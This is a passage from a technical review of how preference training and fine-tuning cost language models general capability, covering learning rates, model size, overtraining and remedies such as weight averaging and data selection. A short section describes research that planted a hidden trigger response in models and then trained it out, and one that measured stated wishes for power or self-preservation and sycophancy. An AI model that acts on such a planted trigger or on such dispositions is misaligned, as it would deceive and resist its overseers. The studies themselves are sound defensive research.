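| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
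| β | 0.1, applied to the whole answer | 0.5, applied to the average per token |
| Tests of other skills | Multiple choice | Written labels and JSON |

Li's and Yuan's results may differ mostly because they used different tests. Li used ARC-Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, heavy SFT lowered scores on multiple-choice tests like these far less than scores on written answers. Yuan's model might therefore have shown no damage on Li's tests, and Li's models might have lost accuracy on a routing task. There is some sign of this in Li's results, where DPO lowered the 3B model's GSM8K score under flexible matching.

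The learning rate is the next most likely cause. Yuan and Pollanen used the same rate, which was 50 times as high as Li's. The gap is less meaningful for Li's 1.5B runs, which trained all the weights, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate. But Li's 7B runs used LoRA too. Repeating Joshi and colleagues' learning-rate experiment with DPO instead of SFT would show whether a lower rate also protects other skills in preference training.

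β matters more than the numbers 0.1 and 0.5 suggest. For two 100-token answers, Li's setting cuts a pair's weight to 0.01 once the margin reaches 0.46 nats per token. Yuan's does so only at 9.2 nats per token, so it allows twenty times as much suppression. This probably isn't enough to cause damage by itself. SimPO also averages over tokens and has no reference model to hold it back, but it did almost no harm to Li's 1.5B model on the multiple-choice tests.

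The source of the pairs could matter because of the squeezing effect. Li's rejected answers came from the model itself, so they were less likely to have low probability under that model. But on-policy pairs did not protect refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and pairs from other models don't always cause visible damage. Most of Sinha and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback left MT-Bench scores almost unchanged, though two ORPO runs collapsed.

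Training on Yuan's pairs at Li's learning rate, then giving the model both kinds of test, would distinguish between two of these explanations. More simply, a team with its own checkpoint can test it on a few short written tasks during training. Yuan's routing test had only 160 questions, and accuracy on it had already fallen by almost 9 points after 20 of the 180 training steps.

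## Why model size and long pretraining change the risk

Further training can harm a small model more than a large one, and models with around half a billion parameters seem most at risk. There are three plausible explanations. A small model may have too little capacity to hold both old and new skills. Long pretraining may have left it more easily damaged by changes to its weights. Or it may start with weaker skills and need more training to reach the same standard. Each explanation has some experimental support, but most of the experiments started with models that had not yet been instruction-tuned.

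### The 2022 finding that only small models lost ability

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on human preferences. They compared each trained model with its pretrained version on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. When the prompt contained only the question, models below about 10 billion parameters scored lower after training, while the 13 and 52 billion parameter models scored higher. Bai and colleagues called the losses "severe" and the gains an "alignment bonus".

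The bonus disappeared when the prompt also contained a few solved examples. A raw model can learn from such examples how to answer a question, so the large models had probably learned to answer without them rather than gained knowledge. An instruct checkpoint can already do this, so further training is unlikely to bring the same bonus again, even at 52 billion parameters.

Bai and colleagues thought large models did better because, as earlier research had found, they forget less when they learn something new. They also warned that conclusions from small models might not hold for large ones.

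It is unclear whether the 10-billion-parameter boundary still holds. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how alignment problems change with model size, but all its evidence on the alignment tax comes from work published between 2021 and 2024. More recent experiments on instruct checkpoints show no simple rule. Li found almost no loss at either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The 8B models lost more than the smaller ones when Geng and colleagues ran SFT on weak answers and when Joshi and colleagues ran SFT at a high learning rate. When Joshi and colleagues used a low rate, their 8B model lost less.

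None of those comparisons included a model above 10 billion parameters, but larger instruct models can also lose performance. In the 2026 experiments on training with another model's answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at math, and a short repair run did not fully restore its performance.

### Longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune

Small models are also now trained on far more text for their size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Makers of small models use far more than that, because extra pretraining improves a model without making it more expensive to run.

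In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long pretraining has a downside. They took public checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B and used SFT to teach each one to follow instructions. One dataset was the chosen answers from Anthropic's preference data. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that gave the best AlpacaEval score, and they averaged three runs.

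Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better scores. After fine-tuning, the OLMo-1B checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint, and about 2 points lower on several general tests. Its scores were roughly the same as those of the checkpoint trained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss is only two or three points, and estimate that it starts at about 2.5 trillion tokens. They tested no OLMo-1B checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion, so the evidence for the decline comes largely from one late checkpoint.

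A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This could be because larger models are safer, or because the 7B model had been trained on much less text for its size.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, where the decline starts | 2.5 trillion | 2,500 |
| OLMo 7B, no decline so far | 3 trillion | 430 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
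| SmolLM3-3B | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters is what matters, the 7B model would reach the same point only at about 17.5 trillion tokens. It also belongs to a later generation, OLMo 2, so the two models differ in more than size.

### Why sensitivity might grow

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has pretrained. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised the models' loss on web text, and this increase grew steadily with pretraining. At first the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, so more pretraining still lowered their loss after noise was added. Later their sensitivity grew faster, and more pretraining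 raised that loss. With more noise, this reversal came earlier in pretraining.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate could prevent the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If someone then adds noise to its weights, learning one more feature of strength s changes the final loss by

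(2dγ² − s) × s

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature lowers the loss by s², but the noise can now disturb that feature too, which adds 2dγ²s. If 2dγ² is 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers the final loss by 6, while a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The weak features come last, so long pretraining eventually adds only features that cost more than they bring.

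For fine-tuning, let f be the strength that the new task requires of the same feature. Having learned the feature in pretraining then changes the final loss on the old task by

(f − s)² − s²

The loss rises if f is more than twice s. For example, if s is 1 and f is 3, the loss rises by 3. If the network had never learned the feature, the feature would have stayed at zero during fine-tuning and could not have been exaggerated. Language models are not linear networks, so the calculation shows only that overtraining is possible.

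### Learning-rate decay as another cause

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so the late OLMo-1B checkpoints differ from the early ones in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the lower rate causes much of the fragility.

Their argument concerns sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In a valley with curvature a, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηa). The distance shrinks only if a is below 2/η. At a rate of 0.001, training can settle only in valleys with curvature below 2,000, but at 0.0001 the limit is 20,000. Lowering the rate lets the model settle in a much narrower valley, and a later fine-tuning step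 of ordinary size can push it out. Language models use more complicated optimizers, so this limit is only a guide.

SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B are useful tests because their makers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting also changed little over trillions of tokens of pretraining, then jumped when the decay began.

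Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational. Token count may also matter, since Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that longer pretraining increased sensitivity. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the two causes are hard to separate. Sharpness is also an incomplete explanation, because Springer and colleagues found that it predicted the damage from very small weight changes but underestimated the damage from larger ones, including fine-tuning.

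A sharp starting point acts much like a high learning rate. In fine-tuning runs on OLMo-1B, Rofin and colleagues found that doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the improvement in loss. Suppose a small step improves the loss by 1 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, and a step twice as large improves it by 1.5 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Improving the loss by 6 would then take six small steps, which rotate the representations by 6 degrees, or four large steps, which rotate them by 8. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning later, sharper checkpoints also changed the representations more for the same improvement in loss.

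### Replications, and what they mean for instruct checkpoints

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with three random seeds and again found that ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results from later pretraining checkpoints. The decline shrank or disappeared when they mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. With this mixing, the last checkpoint gave the best result on one of the two datasets, so its extra pretraining was still useful and the damage came from the abrupt switch to new data. But the team used the same OLMo-1B pretraining run, so it is uncertain whether other 1B models would begin to decline at a similar point in pretraining.

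*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives partial support. It measures whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads a model to a different solution. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable, but could make language models, including OLMo, less stable. This instability is a related kind of fragility, but it doesn't measure lost ability.

All these experiments fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, whereas the maker of an instruct checkpoint has already fine-tuned it. A team that downloads the checkpoint also can't choose a shorter pretraining run, so they need to know how much ability the model loses from a given amount of further training. Longer pretraining can increase that loss even if it still gives a better final model. The 7B result therefore doesn't show that a 7B instruct checkpoint is robust.

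The sensitivity probably carries over to instruction-tuned models to some extent, because instruction tuning starts from the weights that pretraining left after the learning rate had fallen, and often ends with a low rate of its own. But it also changes those weights and could make the model less sensitive. The fine-tuning experiments used SFT, so they do not show how DPO or GRPO would affect a heavily pretrained model. A direct test would be to add noise of the same size to a base model and its instruct version, then compare how far their scores fall. A short DPO run on the instruct version would then show whether the noise test predicts real damage.

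### Small models over-optimize sooner

Small models can also get worse at the task that preference training is meant to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three preference losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

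As the models drifted further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. At the same β, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. But with a weak constraint on drift, even the 6.9B model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

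The win rates fitted a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had used for reinforcement learning:

gain = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks and then returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. At that point the drift in nats is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A model that drifts quickly can therefore go from its best result to no gain within one run.

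Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the preference data, such as length. They measured how well an answer's length predicted the increase in its probability after training. The link was much stronger in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. Given the same preference pairs, a small model might therefore learn to write more, while a larger model learns something about quality.

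All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the number at which OLMo-1B declined, so catastrophic overtraining is unlikely to explain the difference. But the 1B model probably also produced worse summaries to begin with. Size may matter less in reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. As Canale notes, Gao and colleagues found that the trained model's size had only a weak effect, though they compared just two sizes. SimPO's ranking changed between Li's 3B and 7B models, which is another reason to retune a method for each size.

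### How much training a correction takes

Canale measured how the effort needed to correct a model changes with its size, using seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He trained each with LoRA until it met a fixed target on two-choice questions. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky stated dispositions (such as a wish for power or self-preservation), and at most 55% sycophancy (agreement with a view the user had just stated). A correction counted only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

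He fitted the compute needed to a power law, N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent α was −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy. Each example takes compute in proportion to N, so the number of examples needed scales as N^(α−1). The table shows what the fits predict for a model ten times as large.

| Behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest | Examples needed | Computing needed |
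|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 0.09 times | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48% at every size | 0.3 times | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.8 times | 8 times |

Large models thus need far fewer examples to stop giving false answers, but this is partly because they start close to the target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. Starting rates can't explain the result for dispositions, because they barely changed with size. The sycophancy exponent, which fell to 0.83 when he added two more runs at 72B, is too uncertain to show whether the number of examples needed changes with size.

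These exponents measure the effort needed to reach a target and don't account for capability lost along the way. MMLU served only as a check, so a correction that lowered the score by 1.9 points counted the same as one that didn't lower it. The smallest model, at 0.5B, lost MMLU accuracy during training and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions.

Canale repeated those two corrections on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found the same thing. The smallest model never met either target. Excluding it raised the exponent for dispositions from 0.30 to 0.85, so the number of examples hardly varied among the larger models. The difficulty may therefore mostly affect models below about a billion parameters, rather than easing steadily up to 10 billion.

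Canale used instruct checkpoints in only one experiment, in which he planted a hidden response to a trigger phrase and then trained it away. When the training included the trigger, removing the response took 128 to 256 examples at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so a small instruct checkpoint doesn't always need more examples than a large one.

### Telling the three explanations apart

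Limited capacity cannot be the only cause of forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models at several learning rates. Among versions that fitted the training data equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability, although their capacity was the same. Capacity may still limit what a small model can learn. *EvoLM* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which gains from fine-tuning depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining data.

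The fragile-weights explanation has the cleanest evidence, because researchers can compare checkpoints of a single model without changing its size. It applies to models of any size after long pretraining or a sharp fall in the learning rate. Small models are at risk mainly because their makers train them on so much text per parameter.

Weaker starting skills can increase the damage, because the model needs more training to reach its target and its existing skills may be easier to disrupt. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a log-probability 0.1 nats higher than the most likely wrong answer, and a stronger model has a lead of 2 nats. If training cuts both leads by 0.5 nats, only the weaker model switches to the wrong answer. But a weak model also has less accuracy to lose. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a model at 45% can fall about 20 points before it reaches chance,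 while a model at 70% can fall 45. This may be why the 8B model lost more than the 1B model in Joshi and colleagues' harshest runs.

Researchers could use public checkpoints to separate these causes. They could take a fully pretrained 1B model and an earlier checkpoint of a 7B model with the same general scores, then give both the same instruction tuning and the same DPO run. A larger drop in the 1B model's scores would point to capacity or fragile weights, since the starting skills would match. They could then run the same test on SmolLM3 checkpoints from just before and just after the learning rate fell to see how much fragility contributes. The cause matters because a lower learning rate may protect fragile weights but cannot give a 0.5B model more capacity.

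## Methods that reduce the capability cost

The simplest protection is a lower learning rate, which was enough to eliminate a 33-point drop in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Other methods change the loss function, the training data or the weights after training. Many of them work partly by making the model change less, so they also lose some of the alignment gain. In the experiments below, training on a small, selected share of the preference pairs gave the best trade-off between alignment gain and capability loss. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones takes little enough compute to try after almost any training run.

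### A stronger penalty on drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts β × KL( π ‖ π₀ ) from the average reward, so a larger β penalizes drift from the starting model π₀ more heavily. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, then trained it using PPO with β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced the drop in scores on reading, common-sense and translation tests, but they also lowered the reward. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its highest reward.

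In DPO, the best β depends on how long training lasts, and a low β can work if training stops early. Najafi and Fyshe trained SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, with β = 0.01. It won 71.8% of comparisons with its starting version after one pass through the data, but only 53.2% after five. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had collapsed by the end of training with β = 0.01, but with β = 0.05 it finished by winning 51.4% of comparisons.

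The penalty's main weakness is that it applies only to the prompts used in training. A model trained on requests for advice can stay close to the checkpoint on those requests and still drift when asked for category labels or answers to number puzzles. The penalty also adds little when on-policy training already keeps drift low, as in most of Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs.

### Replaying earlier data

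Replay mixes some of the model's earlier training data into the new training, so that the updates must also preserve what the model learned from it:

objective = average reward + λ × average log-probability of the replayed text

Lin and colleagues set λ by changing how much pretraining text they replayed, from a quarter of the amount of alignment data to four times as much. Replay gave a better tradeoff than weight averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common sense and translation. The researchers suspect that the replayed text covered too few abilities. Even the largest amount, 1.6 billion tokens, is about 0.13% of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.

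Replay is harder with an instruct checkpoint because the abilities most at risk come from post-training, and few developers publish all of that data. A team can instead have the checkpoint answer a few thousand ordinary prompts before training starts, then mix those answers into the training data. In the 2026 experiments on imitating other models, a short run on such answers restored most of the lost mathematical ability, although that run took place after the main training.

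### An SFT term on the chosen answers

DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Adding an SFT term makes it costly to lower the chosen one:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(c|x)

This term prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing even though its training loss included the term. The term protects the chosen answers in the training set, and other outputs benefit only if they are similar enough to those answers.

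Results from Najafi and Fyshe show how far SFT on chosen answers can go without DPO, although they present their method, MMPO, as a form of preference optimization. Its loss is

loss = −log( exp(s_c) + exp(s_r) ) − log σ( s_c − s_r )

where s_c is log π(c|x) plus a number that does not change during training, and s_r is the same for the rejected answer. The second logarithm can be rewritten:

log σ( s_c − s_r ) = s_c − log( exp(s_c) + exp(s_r) )

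Substituting this into the loss leaves only −s_c, so the rejected answer has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary SFT on the chosen answers. MMPO's β appears only in the fixed number, which explains why changing it had almost no effect.

For each model, the table compares the starting point with the version that had the highest win rate. Each cell gives the win rate, then the average accuracy on ten general tests.

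| Model | SFT on chosen answers (MMPO) | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 68.1 / 34.1 | 16.3 / 32.8 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 67.5 / 36.5 | 71.8 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.3 / 43.9 | 51.5 / 43.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4 / 54.8 | 64.5 / 57.4 |

SFT was much better on two of the three smallest models, while DPO was better on both measures at 8B. The chosen answers were probably much better than the smallest of these SFT-only models could write. An instruct checkpoint may already write better answers than those in the dataset, in which case the SFT term trains it towards worse ones, as happened when Geng and colleagues trained Llama models on weak answers. The term is safest when the chosen answers come from the checkpoint itself or are clearly better than its own.

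### On-policy data and on-policy distillation

A model forgets less when trained on its own answers because this training keeps its output distribution closer to the original. Chen and colleagues measured how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained and forgot under three training methods. REINFORCE, an older form of reinforcement learning, uses each answer's reward directly, without comparing it to a group average. Each table cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tests.

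| Trained task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On-policy data lowers the risk of capability loss but does not remove it. GRPO lost almost nothing on other tasks, but it gained 7 points less than SFT on IFEval. REINFORCE usually gained less than GRPO, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 7.7 points on other tasks after REINFORCE training on IFEval.

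Sampling new answers at every step takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues found that sampling only at the start of each pass through the data takes less and works nearly as well. The current model answers the training prompts, a program keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them with ordinary SFT. On IFEval and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as or higher than with SFT on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Sampling only once, from the starting checkpoint, did not prevent severe forgetting.

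These methods need a reliable way to score answers. A program can check a sum or a word limit, but for tone or helpfulness a team needs a reward model, and training may reinforce answers that the reward model scores too highly. A language model also learns little from reinforcement learning on prompts that it almost never answers well.

On-policy distillation can help with such prompts. The student writes an answer y, and training then moves its probabilities for each next token towards a teacher's:

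loss = sum over positions t of KL( π(·|x, y before t) ‖ π_teacher(·|x, y before t) )

Training compares the student with the teacher at every token of the student's answer, so a 300-token answer gives 300 comparisons, even if the final result is wrong. Because the student wrote the answer, training corrects the student's own mistakes. The Qwen team trained its small Qwen3 models partly this way. The version that Joshi and colleagues tested, with a copy of the model as the teacher, clearly beat SFT on only one of three tasks.

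The teacher must be better than the student at the task, and in the method's simplest form both must divide text into the same tokens. The teacher's probabilities may also be poor guidance if the student's answer is already badly wrong. A team could also use the starting checkpoint as the teacher on prompts unrelated to the new task, to penalize drift where the usual KL penalty doesn't apply.

### Averaging the weights from before and after training

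Weight averaging happens after training and needs no extra data. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the trained ones, the averaged model is

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. With LoRA, interpolating between them only requires multiplying the added matrices' contribution by α, so a team can test several values in the time it takes to run the benchmarks.

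Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation from the original model. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B by sampling 32 answers per prompt, fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward, and repeating the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened. Every method reduced this decline but also lowered the reward somewhat, and averaging had a better Pareto frontier than nearly all the others.

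Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so an average of both is less likely to fail when one feature is misleading. Averaging helps only if the old and new tasks can use the same features, which is most plausible in the early layers, where a network represents words and simple patterns. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the other scores improved.

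They then gave three blocks of layers separate values of α, chosen so that the averaged model still assigned high probability to the trained model's best answers. Three blocks worked better than a single value and slightly better than six or nine blocks. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, the method raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, but with 805 prompts that could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that averaging recovered a little ability without a measurable loss of alignment.

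Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2. Under their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change made by training, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that this setting did not reduce alignment. They may have meant a weight of 0.2 on the original model, so a team should test the whole range of α.

Hugging Face used averaging on SmolLM3, a more recent small model, whose score on long inputs had fallen after preference training. The team traced the drop mainly to the earlier training on worked reasoning, though the preference data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. It averaged the preference-trained checkpoints, then combined the result, weighted 0.9, with an earlier checkpoint that handled long inputs well, weighted 0.1. This restored the base model's score on RULER, a test of long inputs, up to 128,000 tokens. Keeping earlier checkpoints can therefore be useful, but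 someone who downloads only the final model usually has just that one to average with.

### Projecting updates away from general abilities

Averaging undoes part of the whole change, whether it was useful or harmful. Gradient projection tries to remove the harmful part during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call their version OGPSA. They first calculate a reference gradient g_i for each ability they want to protect, using about 200 examples of each. For a small weight change Δθ,

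change in reference loss i ≈ g_i · Δθ

The loss stays roughly constant if the update is at right angles to g_i. The method therefore turns the reference gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of the safety gradient g that lies along them:

g_new = g − U( Uᵀg )

For example, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the direction to protect is (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4). With a small learning rate η, an ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about 25η and a projected step lowers it by about 16η, so safety training is slower. Projection also removes any overlap that would have helped the protected capability, because the formula subtracts the part of the gradient along (1, 0) whichever way it points.

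The directions change as the model trains, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. When they calculated them only once, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which was about the same as without protection. With regular updates, it scored 3.4%, compared with 3.3% before training.

Protection also depended on the reference data. Using only examples of helpful answers left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while using only examples about factual errors raised it to 3.2% but lowered the score on a test of helpfulness and honesty. Using both gave the best balance. The guarantee covers only the chosen reference losses, and only for small steps, so abilities missing from the reference data may still get worse.

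### Four remedies on the same safety data

Sun and colleagues compared projection with three other remedies, using 10,000 examples of safe and unsafe answers. The table shows the results for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
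| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Mixing in general data from UltraFeedback protected the other scores but removed nearly all of the safety gain. Weight averaging undid 85% of the IFEval loss and kept 40% of the safety gain. Projection undid slightly more of the loss and kept 71% of the gain. The table includes only one ratio for weight averaging, however, and another might have done better.

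Projection did not improve every safety score. On a test of stereotyped answers, the Llama model's score fell from 89.9 to 75.9 with projection, to 70.3 with ordinary DPO, and to 88.9 with averaging. LoRA's effect was even less predictable. It reduced the IFEval loss in the table, but when the same model went through SFT and then DPO, its IFEval score fell to 16.8 with LoRA and to 43.3 without it.

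On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO had lowered the IFEval score by only one point, so projection had little loss to prevent. Projection still raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. This gain is surprising because removing part of the gradient should slow safety training. Projection may have kept the model from over-optimizing, or the difference may be due to chance.

Projection clearly helped the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. SFT alone lowered its IFEval score from 22.6 to 17.2, while SFT with projection raised it to 23.8. Both methods raised its StrongReject score from 38.4 to about 86.

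Sun and colleagues also report an average gain, but it is unreliable because it averages relative changes over ten tests. For SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain was 39.1% with projection and 33.9% without it. Ordinary SFT would be ahead if SimpleQA were excluded, where it scored 0.8% and projection scored 3.6%. Projection also lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

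### Scoring preference pairs by risk

All these methods leave the preference data unchanged. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents BALIGN, a method that removes the preference pairs most likely to damage the model's capabilities. BALIGN gives each pair three risk scores and needs at most one pass of the data through the starting checkpoint.

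The first score uses the reference margin, here averaged over tokens so that long answers don't dominate:

margin = log π₀(c|x) / length of c − log π₀(r|x) / length of r

A large positive margin means that the checkpoint already prefers the chosen answer, so training on the pair causes drift and teaches little. If the margin is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer, which may take large weight changes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the risk is 0.75 times a positive margin or 0.25 times the size of a negative one. A margin of +0.4 nats per token has a risk of 0.3, and a margin of −0.4 has a risk of 0.1.

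The second score is based on the difference in length between the two answers. Let ρ_c and ρ_r be the average change in log-probability per token that training has caused in each answer. The reward margin then splits into two parts:

reward margin = (average of ρ_c and ρ_r) × (difference in length) + (ρ_c − ρ_r) × (average length)

Only the second part reflects a change in the per-token probability of one answer relative to the other. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05 nats. The reward margin rises by 10 nats and the DPO loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about quality. For Llama, the risk is half the length difference in either direction.

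The third score measures how much the words in a pair overlap with those in general test questions. It uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and counts rare words more heavily. Kim and colleagues argue that training on pairs worded like these questions changes the model weights that general abilities depend on.

To test each score, they sorted the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by risk and divided them into five equal buckets. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each bucket separately. Each cell gives the gain in preference accuracy, followed by the average loss on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K.

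| Bucket | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 3.33 / 0.08 | 3.20 / 0.38 | 3.80 / 0.95 |
| Second | 3.46 / 0.37 | 2.95 / 0.82 | 3.93 / 1.43 |
| Third | 4.02 / 0.52 | 2.26 / 1.77 | 3.42 / 0.73 |
| Fourth | 3.33 / 0.84 | 3.20 / 1.35 | 2.61 / 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 1.75 / 3.48 | 3.12 / 2.19 | 1.67 / 0.85 |

The reference margin was the best predictor of capability loss. The riskiest fifth of the pairs reduced capability by 3.48 points for a gain of 1.75, while the safest fifth reduced it by 0.08 for a gain of 3.33. Length difference predicted the loss less evenly and had little effect on the gain.

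Word overlap predicted the gain but not the loss of general abilities. If similar wording damaged those abilities, the loss should have risen with overlap, so this is evidence against that explanation. Pairs that look like exam questions may simply contain little about helpfulness or harmlessness.

A one-point difference between buckets could be chance. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, the difference between their five-test averages has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, mostly because HumanEval is so small. The gap between the safest and riskiest reference-margin buckets is well above that. But the riskiest bucket may also contain many very short answers, whose per-token averages vary most, so the reference margin may not be the cause of the gap.

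### What the selected pairs gained and lost

BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds up each pair's scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the word-overlap score counts double. Kim and colleagues kept 5% of the pairs, or about 2,200, and ran three passes of DPO on them. The most useful comparison in the table is with the random 5%. Each cell again gives the gain, then the loss.

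| Data and checkpoint | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.76 / 5.35 | 3.16 / 2.09 | 4.61 / 0.86 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.33 / 2.31 | 1.92 / 1.13 | 3.39 / 0.38 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.67 / 5.42 | 7.00 / 1.08 | 10.82 / 0.93 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.06 / 1.49 | 3.46 / 0.70 | 8.37 / 0.13 |

When Llama was trained for harmlessness, using all the data raised harmlessness by 8.67 points but lowered capability by 5.42. The selected 5% raised harmlessness by 10.82 points and lowered capability by only 0.93. A random 5% raised harmlessness by 7.00 points and lowered capability by 1.08, so selection mainly improved the gain in harmlessness. Most of the reduction in capability loss came from training on less data. Three passes over the full set take about 1,000 updates, compared with 50 for the selected pairs.

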